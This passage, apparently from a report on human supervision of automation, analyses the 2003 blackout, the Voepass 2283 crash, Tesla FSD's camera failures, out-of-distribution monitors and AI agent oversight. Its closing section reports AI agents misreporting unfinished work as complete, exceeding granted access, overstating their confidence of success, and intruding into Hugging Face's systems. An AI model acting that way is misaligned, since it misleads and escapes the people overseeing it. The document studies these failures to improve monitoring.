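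A second device helps if the two fail independently. When staff test both at the same time, the chance that both are broken averages T²/(3M²), or about 0.013% with the original figures. But if 5% of failures disable both devices at once, these add about 0.05%, nearly four times as much. Two copies of the same software can share a much larger fraction of their failures.

### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

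On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The US-Canadian task force that investigated it traced part of the cause to the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The software that produced the control room's alarms stopped working at 14:14 without any indication that it had failed, and the operators kept relying on it.

The server running the software failed at 14:41, and a backup took over. The stalled alarm program moved to the backup, and that server failed 13 minutes later. The failures triggered automatic messages to the computer staff, who restarted the system without checking with the operators that the alarms were working again. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring operators phoned about problems on the network, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen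 no alarms and gave the calls too little weight. They did not realise that the alarm system had failed until about 15:42, almost an hour and a half after it stopped. The uncontrolled collapse began less than half an hour later.

Operators who see no alarms cannot tell from that alone whether the grid is healthy or the alarm system has failed. This is the problem of an unobservable failure region, except that the hidden state is in the warning device. General Electric, which supplied the alarm software, later found a fault that appeared only when two processes changed the same data at the same time. The company said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering it. By the 3/n rule, that record was consistent with up to one such failure in a million hours, and it could not be used to estimate how long a failure would go unnoticed.

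The remedy is a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, that shows the alarms are running. Equipment outside the alarm system sends it a test event every minute, and a separate timer alerts the operators if the matching alarm does not appear. A fault then stays hidden for a minute or two instead of an hour and a half. This is much like Bainbridge's "alarms on alarms". It shortens the test interval in the formula to a minute, but the alarms are still unavailable until someone repairs them.

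The test event must follow the same path as a real alarm, from the incoming measurement to the operator's screen. At FirstEnergy, a signal showing only that the server was on would have looked normal for 27 minutes after the alarms stopped. The timer also needs its own power supply and its own way to alert the operators. When the timer goes off, the operators should assume they may have missed other alarms, check the main readings directly, and ask operators in neighbouring control rooms what they can see.

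## Alerting the operator in time to act

FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms because their alarm software had stopped, but the alarms on Voepass flight 2283 were working. In the 66 minutes before the aircraft stalled, at least ten caution alerts sounded in the cockpit, all with the same single chime. The last two correctly indicated that ice was slowing the aircraft towards a stall, but the crew did not carry out the procedure for either.

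An alert prevents a failure only if the operator notices it, works out what it means and acts in time. Engineers can estimate how long these steps take and compare the total with the time the alert provides.

### The time budget

Suppose a system will fail D seconds after an alert if nobody acts, and needs s seconds to respond once somebody does. The lead time is D − s, and the operator's three steps have to fit inside it:

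noticing + diagnosing + acting ≤ D − s.

In the fouled tank, D was 11.3 minutes and s was seven, which gave the lead time of 4.3 minutes.

A budget based on average times is too optimistic. Suppose operators need 60 seconds on average for the three steps, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. If response times follow a normal distribution, about 31% of responses will be late with a lead time of 75 seconds. Getting 99% of them in on time takes a lead time of about 130 seconds. Operators are sometimes on the phone or dealing with something else, so the slowest responses are probably slower than a normal distribution predicts.

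An operator may also have to wait for someone else before acting. A pilot normally asks a controller before descending, and the controller may delay the descent because another aircraft is below. The time budget should include that wait, or the procedure should state when the pilot can descend without waiting.

### The last four minutes of control

The de-icing boots on flight 2283 were already faulty at takeoff. When the fault chime sounded during the climb, the captain said the system was out of order, according to CENIPA. The first officer said that nobody had entered the fault in the technical log, and that they would have to fly at 11,000 feet to avoid ice. The captain did not answer, and the aircraft climbed to 17,000 feet.

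The final minutes went as follows, with times in UTC:

| Time | Event | Crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16:17:41 | The ice detector has just sounded for the third time in about six minutes | Switch on the de-icing system |
| 16:18:24 | Controller asks them to stay at 17,000 feet | Captain has said they are ready to descend, and accepts |
| 16:18:58 | Chime: de-icing fault | Switch the system off nine seconds later |
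| 16:19:27 | Chime: degraded performance, at 185 knots and losing 10 knots a minute | Talking to the controller, then briefing the arrival |
| 16:20:05 | Speed still falling | First officer mentions "quite a lot of ice" and switches the de-icing on; captain says it isn't working |
| 16:20:33 | Controller gives them a new heading point and promises a descent in about two minutes | Captain starts a right turn on the autopilot |
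| 16:20:57 | Chime: increase speed, at 171 knots with 44% excess drag | Switch the de-icing off four seconds later |
| 16:21:09 | Stall warning; the autopilot disconnects | Have just selected more engine power |
| 16:21:22 | Recovery is no longer possible | |

In the 90 seconds between the two performance alerts, the pilots briefed the arrival and completed the descent checklist. They never asked for an immediate descent or declared an emergency. Their first action against the loss of speed was to select more power, and by then the aircraft was vibrating and losing height.

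When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled left and its left wing stalled. The nose dropped, and both pilots pulled back on their controls, although the correct response to a stall is to push forward. The rudder then swung hard to the right. CENIPA could not determine whether the pilots had pushed the pedals or ice on the tail had moved the rudder, but it found no sign of the aileron reversal that had occurred at Roselawn.

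### Applying the budget

The aircraft could have regained speed quickly by descending. At 17,000 feet, an indicated 185 knots is a true speed of about 124 metres per second, so a descent of 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 metres per second) has a slope of about 6%. On that slope, gravity adds roughly 50 knots of indicated speed a minute, five times the rate at which the ice was slowing the aircraft.

The table below assumes 10 seconds for the aircraft to respond and 60 seconds for the crew to notice, diagnose and act. The last row is for the revised monitoring software that ATR released in June 2025. When ATR's engineers ran the accident flight through it, the final degraded-performance alert came 31 seconds earlier.

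| Alert | Time to stall warning | Lead time | Left after a 60-second response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increase speed | 13 s | 3 s | −57 s |
| Degraded performance | 102 s | 92 s | 32 s |
| Degraded performance, revised software | 133 s | 123 s | 63 s |

The increase-speed alert came too late for a crew that still had to work out what was wrong. It could have helped only by triggering a practised movement, such as pushing the nose down. The degraded-performance alert allowed enough time, but a crew that spent 40 seconds finishing a radio call and a briefing would have used up the spare time.

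Based on speed alone, the aircraft would have taken about two and a half minutes to reach its 161-knot minimum for icing. The stall warning came after 1.7 minutes, at about 169 knots according to FlightGlobal's report on the preliminary findings. The 161-knot figure applies to gentle turns, but the autopilot's target was a bank of 27 degrees, and it overshot to 32. At 32 degrees the wings need 18% more lift, which raises the stalling speed by about 9%. The turn therefore raised the lowest recoverable speed while the aircraft was slowing towards it.

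The same crew had escaped a similar situation earlier that day. On the flight to Cascavel, the degraded-performance and increase-speed alerts came on together. The crew asked to descend because of ice, and the controller promptly agreed. They descended 2,000 feet with the wings level, and the alerts went out about two and a half minutes after coming on. The speed had fallen to 161 knots, 6 knots below the minimum for the aircraft weight set on the monitor. About 50 seconds after the alerts came on, the crew were resetting the de-icing system. A response at that pace would have left little time to spare on the accident flight.

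### Why the alerts changed nothing

That earlier descent shows that the crew knew a way out, so the chime explains the accident better than ignorance of the remedy does. Of the ten chimes in CENIPA's account of the flight, six signalled ice, two signalled a de-icing fault, and only two came from the performance monitor. A pilot who guessed the chime's meaning from experience would have guessed de-icing.

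CENIPA infers that the pilots mistook the increase-speed alert for another de-icing fault, because they switched the de-icing system off four seconds after it sounded. The timing supports this. The fault chime had sounded twice earlier in the flight, first 39 seconds and later 77 seconds after the crew switched the system on. The increase-speed chime came 52 seconds after they switched it on for the last time, about when they would have expected another fault. They had responded to the two real faults in seven and nine seconds. If CENIPA is right, the crew noticed the final alert and acted on it faster than before, but misdiagnosed it. No remark on the cockpit recording confirms or rules this out.

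This does not explain why the pilots said nothing after the first performance alert, because the de-icing system was already off. The alert's chime sounded while they were talking to the controller. CENIPA suggests inattentional deafness, in which someone absorbed in one task does not notice a sound they can physically hear. Earlier in the flight, a personal conversation had also distracted them from the ice.

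The procedure might not have conveyed much urgency even to a crew that looked it up. For the degraded-performance alert, the minimum speed was 175 knots, 10 knots above a speed the pilots had marked on their dials before take-off, and they were already flying at 185. The procedure also called for a change of flight path and recommended accelerating to 195 knots, but it did not require the crew to do this from memory. For the lowest alert, the only instruction was to monitor the speed and the ice.

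Habit also contributed to the accident. Other Voepass crews had let performance alerts pass without the required response. UKFSC's *ATR 72 Loss of Control in Flight* (2026), a summary for a British aviation-safety audience, treats the accident as an example of people gradually accepting defects and broken procedures. CENIPA agrees that habit contributed, but lists the design of the alert as "undetermined", meaning that it may have contributed. The two explanations are compatible, because crews can easily get into the habit of ignoring a chime that usually means a familiar fault.

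### Experiments on watching automation

Laboratory studies can separate some of these causes because the experimenter decides when the automation fails and what else the person has to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

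After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures. They had other work to do and came to rely on the routine. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability, which qualifies Bainbridge's pessimism about human vigilance, at least for sessions of half an hour. Supervisors in cockpits and control rooms, however, usually have other work.

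Driving simulators allow similar tests with silent failures. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns after silent automation* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019), 30 drivers supervised a simulated car travelling at 70 miles per hour on a motorway. The automation switched itself off 12 times for each driver without a warning sound. Each time, the steering wheel moved by 0.2 degrees and a dashboard symbol changed. The drivers had to read roadside signs aloud in both of their drives, and in one they also had to find upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen.

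The drivers eventually took over in all 360 cases. But in 50 of the 356 cases with complete data, the centre of the car had crossed into another lane, and 35 of those happened during the drive with the arrows. Takeover times averaged about 1.5 seconds in one condition and 2.2 in the other. The paper's text gives the shorter time for the arrows task but also states that this task slowed drivers down, so the two figures are probably swapped. A car at 70 miles per hour travels nearly 70 metres in 2.2 seconds.

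Faster takeovers were not always safer. Drivers responded faster on curves, in 1.5 seconds compared with 2.4 on straight roads, because the car visibly failed to follow the bend. But 32 of the 50 lane excursions followed failures on curves, where drivers had more to correct.

Drivers detected every failure in large part because the researchers had told them the automation would fail, and failures came every few minutes. Other studies found many more missed takeovers. According to TU Dresden (2022), when the car gave no warning, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed among people doing another activity, depending on the situation, compared with 24% to 61% among people with no other activity. This conflicts with the motorway study less than it appears to, because Louw and colleagues counted any eventual takeover, however far the car had drifted.

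*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display helps drivers supervise an automated car. In the experiment, 48 drivers supervised a simulated car in a city. Six times, the car failed to recognise a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and gave no warning. One group had an ordinary view. A second saw boxes on the windscreen display around the objects the car had detected, a third saw the car's planned path, and a fourth saw both. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it, or the planned path ran through it.

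Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, about 15%. The average margin before the collision was 1.1 seconds, although the hazard, or a clue to it, had been visible for at least 8 seconds. Drivers did better when the hazard was in plain view, gaining about a second of margin, and did worse at night.

The boxes improved drivers' self-rated awareness of the situation. Showing the planned path increased their trust in the car by about 15 points on its own and 21 with the boxes, on a scale where ratings averaged 46. But the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The displays may still help, because the study had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Wang and colleagues found signs that the displays help by improving awareness. The increase in trust is a concern, because drivers trusted the car more while it was failing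 to detect pedestrians.

### Setting the threshold

An alert with a low threshold comes earlier, which gives the operator more time to act, but it also produces more false alarms. Their frequency depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the hazard is.

A monitor that is right 99% of the time can still give mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose a hazard occurs on one flight in 10,000, and the monitor detects 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 1% of safe flights. In a million flights, it would detect 99 of the 100 hazards and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alert in 100 would be true.

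In general, if p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

Changing one figure at a time shows where improvement has to come from:

| Monitor | Share of alerts that are true |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 1% |
| Perfect detection | 1% |
| False alarms cut to 0.1% | 9% |
| Active only on the 1 flight in 100 where the hazard can occur | 50% |

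Better detection barely changes the share of alarms that are genuine. Running the monitor only in dangerous conditions changes it a lot, but something has to recognise those conditions first. Nothing recognised them on the earlier Voepass flight that lost 20 knots without an alert. ATR's revised software monitors performance throughout the flight, so it doesn't depend on recognising dangerous conditions, but it may produce more false alarms.

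An alert that is correct 1% of the time can still be worth acting on. If a plane crash is 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary descent, descending is worthwhile whenever the chance that it prevents a crash exceeds about one in 100,000. An alert with the same 1% accuracy would not justify an action that is itself dangerous or very expensive. Engineers therefore have to choose the alert threshold and the required action together.

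Operators will learn to expect nothing after an alert, though, because nothing happens after 99 in 100 of them. The share of hazards stopped is the detection rate multiplied by the share of alerts that operators act on. A sensitive monitor that detects 99% of hazards stops only 59% of them if operators respond to 60% of its alerts. A less sensitive monitor that detects 90% stops 86% if operators respond to 95% of its alerts. An airline can measure the response rate from its flight data by counting how often crews descended or accelerated within a minute of an alert.

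There is some evidence that people forgive an occasional false alarm. A study described in DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* gave drivers a takeover request that was either justified or unfounded. Some minutes later, the car silently drifted towards the oncoming lane. Both kinds of request increased the time drivers spent watching the traffic by a similar amount. This result can't be generalized to a fleet where alerts come several times a day.

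Voepass crews also received many alerts that were correct but had no visible consequence. CENIPA attributes this partly to the crews' habit of cruising too high for the aircraft to maintain its proper speed. These aircraft often met the speed condition for the lowest alert from the start of the cruise, so a small fluctuation in drag was enough to trigger it. Flying lower would have addressed this cause, whereas raising the threshold would have suppressed correct alerts.

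### Making an alert harder to ignore or mistake

CENIPA asks the European regulator to work with ATR to consider two changes. The first is to raise the increase-speed alert from a caution to a warning, which is more urgent. The second is to require crews to respond to the degraded-performance alert by immediately regaining speed, to 30 knots above the mark on the dial. CENIPA also wants ATR and the regulator to stop the two alerts from coming on at once, because both are cautions and the manual does not explain which to deal with first.

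Changing the degraded-performance procedure would allow more time to act than giving the final alert a more urgent label. Even with a more urgent label, the final alert would have left only 13 seconds before the stall warning. An immediate response to the earlier alert would have come more than a minute and a half before the stall warning. ATR had not changed the label by July 2026, when CENIPA published its report.

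A separate sound for loss of speed would address the mistaken diagnosis more directly, and a spoken word such as "speed" would leave less to interpret. Crews can learn only a limited number of sounds, so designers should save distinct ones for alerts that need a different action within a minute or two. They could also stop a known fault from sounding the same chime each time someone retries the system. The fault should stay visible on the panel, because silencing it completely would create another silent failure.

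ATR's revised software keeps the two lower alerts on for at least 60 seconds after their cause disappears. This prevents them from flickering on and off and gives the crew time to finish the procedure. In ATR's simulation of the accident flight, the software also gave fewer of the lowest alerts and added a degraded-performance alert about 27 minutes before the actual one. With that much extra time, a crew could be distracted at first and still respond. But this alert would have used the same chime, and the simulation cannot show whether the pilots would have acted on it.

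Every level of alert needs an action that the operator can complete and a colleague can check. "Monitor the speed" fails this test because nobody can see whether a pilot is monitoring. The first level could require the crew to read out the speed and the margin and agree on a lower altitude to request. The second could require them to start down within 30 seconds and tell the controller why. CENIPA also recommends reviewing when crews should use the autopilot's gentler turning mode. Voepass's routine checklist had no items for the cruise, so it did not remind pilots to set the expected-speed marker, which would have made the loss of speed easier to see.

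Practice with silent failures probably helps, though the evidence comes from people who expected the failures. In the motorway study, average takeover time fell from 2.2 seconds at the first failure to 1.6 at the third. Practice also makes failures seem more common than they are. If a real failure occurs in one session in 10,000 and trainers plant one in every hundred simulator sessions, operators will see failures about a hundred times more often in training than at work. Trainers should plant failures without notice and while the operator is busy, because failures are easier to catch when operators expect them or have nothing else to do. The Voepass pilots had completed the required training in icing and stall recovery but still pulled back on the controls when they should have pushed forward.

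If a warning would come too late for a slow but reasonable operator to respond, the system has to act by itself. Its design must also account for an operator who works against it. As flight 2283 stalled, a device called the stick pusher moved the controls forward to lower the nose. The first officer pulled back with more than 10 kilograms of force, which triggered a mechanism that separates the left and right elevators, leaving the pusher in control of only the left one. The angle of attack fell from 24 degrees to about 16, so the pusher was still having an effect, but the first officer's pull had already deepened the stall.

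Automatic action also needs its own source of information, because a car that has failed to recognise a pedestrian will not brake for one. Failures are rare, so a device that acts on every alert will usually act when nothing is wrong. The best actions to automate are therefore those that do little harm when unnecessary. For example, limiting the autopilot to gentle turns after a performance alert requires no diagnosis and makes turns only slightly wider. An automatic descent is harder to justify, because there may be another aircraft below, as there was on flight 2283.

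## Supervising driver assistance and AI agents

Engineers write an autopilot's control laws from known physics, but a car's software learns to recognise a lorry in a camera image from examples rather than written rules. Engineers show a neural network a very large number of labelled images and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. The network can become very accurate on images like those, but the weights do not show which other kinds of image it will get wrong.

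Engineers can still use part of the earlier method to calculate the recoverable region for any obstacle that the car has detected, because stopping distance follows from speed and grip. But they have no equation for when the car will detect an obstacle. A car that travels at 30 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 71 metres to stop. If its cameras recognise a stopped lorry at 150 metres in clear air, it can stop with about 79 metres to spare. If they recognise it only at 50 metres in fog, the car will hit the lorry unless it has already slowed to about 24 metres per second. Engineers can measure both detection distances on a test track, but they can't test every type of lorry in every combination of fog, dust and sunlight.

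### Tesla's cameras in fog, dust and glare

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to alert the driver when the cameras cannot see well enough.

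| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash with FSD engaged |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to the detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, citing four crashes |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, now with nine crashes |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
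| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of them |

The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Of the nine crashes, one killed someone and another caused an injury. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. The deadlines come from NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation appears to be still open, since a chronology in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after mid-October, lists no step in it after the March upgrade.

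In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed silently, without detecting common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave an alert only immediately before impact. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it reported that Tesla's answers had revealed further crashes of the same kind, and that in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A driver can usually see fog, dust or a low sun, but cannot tell whether the cameras are still working well enough. Someone wearing sunglasses may see the road well even when glare has washed out the cameras' view of it. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

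The nine crashes cannot be turned into a crash rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drive with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for separate figures for fog and clear weather. It also thinks crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently. The agency is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

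### Tesla's response

After analysing the crashes, Tesla told NHTSA that its updated detection system "may have affected" three of the nine if it had been installed. According to an Associated Press report published by Newsday (2026), Tesla made the stronger claim that the three would not have happened. NHTSA's wording is more reliable because Tesla made the statement to NHTSA. In neither account does Tesla say that the update would have affected the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

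Tesla also said during an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation in camera performance that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for the test results. Tesla has stated in its manuals and in earlier communications with NHTSA that FSD requires an attentive driver at all times.

Chief executive Elon Musk has defended using only cameras. In messages that Electrek published, he accepted that adding high-resolution radar would be better, but argued that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. This is a serious argument about steering and braking, since a car that acts on a false radar echo from a bridge may brake hard unnecessarily. It is weaker for monitoring. Radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than light does, so a radar that indicates a solid object where the cameras show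 a clear road provides a residual that does not depend on the cameras. The car could respond to the disagreement by slowing gently and alerting the driver.

NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew of a safety gap and a fix for it. That inference is premature while the document's contents are private.

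### What a regulator asks about a learned system

The questions in NHTSA's July letter could also be used to assess other detectors of this kind. NHTSA asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition once it comes into view, then to issue an alert, and then to disengage. Those intervals and the driver's response time make up the time budget. NHTSA also asks how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or dust, and how many detections and alarms were wrong.

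NHTSA has also asked Tesla why it changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and has requested any study of the effect on drivers. Tesla may have been trying to reduce nuisance alerts, but without a chime, drivers see the message only if they look at the screen. The Voepass crew apparently missed several alerts of that kind.

The agency also wants Tesla to define "regressions", a term that appears often in its internal documents. In software, the word usually means that an update has broken something that used to work. Learned systems are prone to this because retraining adjusts many weights at once. In an invented example, an update improves a car's average performance while making it much worse in fog:

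| Conditions | Share of encounters | Misses per 100,000, old version | Misses per 100,000, new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 99% | 10 | 5 |
| Fog | 1% | 20 | 200 |
| All | 100% | 10.1 | 7.0 |

The overall rate falls by 31%, and a driver who has used the old version in fog for a year has no reason to expect trouble. Developers should therefore report results separately for each condition, and a supervisor should treat experience with an earlier version as weak evidence about the current one.

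### Who enforces the limits

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as daylight on well-marked motorways. An exclusion region lists the forbidden conditions instead.

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman argues that the car should enforce its own operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to handle, because drivers often cannot tell where the limits are. "Level 2" is the industry term for a system that controls speed and steering under a driver's supervision, as FSD does. A driver in a mountain pass has no way to judge when haze has become fog, or how worn a lane marking can be before a camera can no longer detect it. Koopman would leave a limit to the driver only if it is clear-cut, such as a car that never responds to traffic lights. A car that stops at most lights but not all is arguably more dangerous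 than one that ignores them, because the driver learns to rely on it.

Koopman's claim about reliance is consistent with the complacency experiments, though he gives no new data. In his hypothetical example, a car stops correctly at 999 stop signs, so the driver learns not to brake, and then it drives through the next one.

Some manufacturers add a camera that watches the driver, but it can also fail silently. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the cabin camera does not monitor the driver when the lens is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla entered a closed section of a California motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they had not confirmed that FSD was active. Even an attentive driver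 would not have solved the problem in NHTSA's investigation, because watching the road does not reveal what the car's road-facing cameras have missed.

Automatic enforcement is limited because a car must detect fog before it can block driving in it. The car can check some conditions without its cameras. For example, it can predict glare on its route by calculating the sun's position from the date, time and place. A weather report can warn of fog, but not of a sudden cloud of dust.

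A manufacturer also has to admit that its system has limits. NHTSA asked Tesla to justify public statements including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and another, by Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes either statement has no reason to watch for conditions the system can't handle.

### Monitoring the domain in aviation

The European aviation regulator, EASA, takes a more formal approach in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA asks applicants to define the operational design domain (ODD) of each learned component. The system should then monitor whether the component's inputs stay within the ODD and whether its outputs and confidence stay within specified limits, and record the results. The paper is guidance, not binding law. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications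 for trustworthy AI.

EASA asks for checks on both the range and the distribution of inputs. Suppose a landing camera is approved for visibility of 1 to 10 kilometres and for the sun up to 60 degrees above the horizon. An approach in haze, with visibility of 1.2 kilometres and the sun at 3 degrees, passes both range checks. But if only four of the camera's 500,000 training images combined thick haze with a low sun, the developers have almost no evidence that it will work in those conditions. A distribution check should catch this, but it requires a measure of how unusual an input is.

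### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

An out-of-distribution score, s(x), rises as an input x becomes less like the training data. The system raises an alert when s(x) exceeds a threshold, τ. Developers usually set τ using familiar inputs that they kept out of training. If 99% of those inputs score below τ, about 1% of familiar inputs will trigger a false alert.

In a simple invented version, the score uses only the brightness and contrast of an image. Let z₁ and z₂ be how far each lies from its training average, in standard deviations, and let

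s = √(z₁² + z₂²).

If both follow independent normal distributions, the share of familiar images that score above τ is exp(−τ²/2). Setting this to 1% gives τ = 3.03.

| Image | Brightness, z₁ | Contrast, z₂ | Score | Alert? | Does the car see the vehicle ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear day | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| Thick fog | 1.0 | −3.5 | 3.6 | Yes | No |
| Low sun | 3.8 | −1.5 | 4.1 | Yes | No |
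| Fresh snow, clear air | 3.2 | 0.6 | 3.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Thin dust | 0.8 | −1.9 | 2.1 | No | No |
| Pale lorry against a pale sky | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | No | No |

The score detects the fog and the low sun, but it gives a false alert in snow and misses the dust. Lowering τ to 2 would catch the dust, but then 13.5% of familiar images would also trigger an alert. Even a 1% false-alert rate is too high if each image can trigger an alert, because a camera that takes 30 images a second would produce about 18 false alerts a minute. Developers need to average the score over a second or more, which shortens the warning time.

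No threshold on the score will flag the image of the pale lorry without also flagging nearly every ordinary image. The image is normal in every respect the score measures, but the network's output for it is wrong.

### Failures on familiar-looking inputs

Practical scores use the network's internal features or its output probabilities instead of brightness and contrast. A classifier turns its raw outputs, a₁, a₂ and so on, into probabilities with

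pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ).

Many monitors flag an input as unfamiliar when the network's highest class probability is low. They can miss unfamiliar inputs because the probabilities only compare the classes the network was trained to recognize. If "clear road" has a raw output of 8 and "vehicle ahead" has 2, "clear road" gets a probability of 99.8%, whether the image shows an empty road or a cloud of dust that produces the same outputs.

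Yucen Lily Li and colleagues examined methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They found that scores based on uncertainty don't distinguish hard inputs from unfamiliar ones. Scores based on features use distance in the network's internal representation as a proxy for unfamiliarity, so they miss new inputs that the network represents much like old ones. For example, a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs can confidently label an aeroplane a cat or a dog if the image contains features that separate the two. The problem persisted with larger models, with more training data, and with training on examples of unusual inputs.

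A perfect novelty score would still miss many errors, because networks also fail on familiar inputs. Suppose a system gets 1% of 9,500 familiar inputs wrong and 20% of 500 unfamiliar ones. It makes 95 errors on the familiar inputs and 100 on the unfamiliar ones. Flagging every unfamiliar input would catch 100 of the 195 errors, or 51%, and would also raise 400 alerts on inputs the system handled correctly.

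Joris Guérin and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it rejects, because very good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. A supervisor should therefore ask what share of the system's actual errors the monitor detects, including errors on familiar inputs. Developers can find such errors by searching in simulation before the system enters service.

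### AI agents and their stated confidence

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands, browse websites or send messages. Its failures include deleting the wrong data, reporting unfinished work as complete and using access its user never meant it to have. A supervisor has no speed or temperature to watch, and a novelty score would flag too much to be useful because nearly every task is new in some respect.

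Because an agent produces text, the user can ask it how likely it is to succeed. The answer is a useful warning only if it is lower when the agent is about to fail. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Jean Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for their probability of success before, during and after their tasks. The agents were overconfident throughout, and some that succeeded on only 22% of tasks predicted a 77% success rate.

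A user who knew that the agent's estimates of success were 55 points too high on average could easily correct the average by subtracting 55. Identifying which tasks will fail is harder. If an agent gives 77% for every task, subtracting 55 corrects the average but leaves every task with the same estimate. Engineers use "calibration" for getting the average right and "discrimination" for distinguishing the tasks that will fail from those that will succeed, which a supervisor needs in order to decide where to look.

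Kaddour and colleagues found that an agent's estimates of its own success tended to distinguish successes from failures better when made before a task than when made in a review afterwards, although the difference was not always statistically significant. This is surprising because the agent has more information once it has finished. When it reviews its own work, it may accept the assumptions that caused its mistakes. Asking it to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates. A critical review can therefore be useful, but a confident answer is not a reason for the user to skip checking.

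Small error rates matter more in long tasks. An agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right completes 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time. A user who checks a few steps and finds them all correct may still have missed an error elsewhere in the task.

### How people supervise agents

Anthropic published field data on its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent act without asking for approval each time in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

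The pattern suggests users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. This could be skilled supervision, since someone who has seen many sessions should know when to intervene. It could also hide growing complacency, because users interrupt only when they notice a problem. The data cannot separate these explanations without a measure of the errors that passed without an interruption. The data also come from the company that sells the product and mostly concern programming, where tests often expose mistakes quickly.

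Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But users are in much the same position as the Voepass crews, for whom most alerts led to nothing. A company can test users' attention directly by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they ought to refuse and counting how many they approve.

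### Discovering the failure afterwards

Supervision can also fail because nobody learns of an agent's action until it is over. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, when Hugging Face had already disclosed it. In August, OpenAI also learned that one of its agents had accessed an Australian government portal in June.

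In both cases the operator found out too late to prevent the event. The dates don't show whether a better indicator was possible, but they give a minimum for how long records must be kept. An operator who takes nine days to discover what an agent did, but keeps backups for only seven, will have overwritten the last clean copy before learning that it is needed.

### Substitutes for a missing indicator

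When no indicator is good enough to predict a failure, the operator can limit what the agent can do, make its actions reversible, or stop it at set points for inspection.

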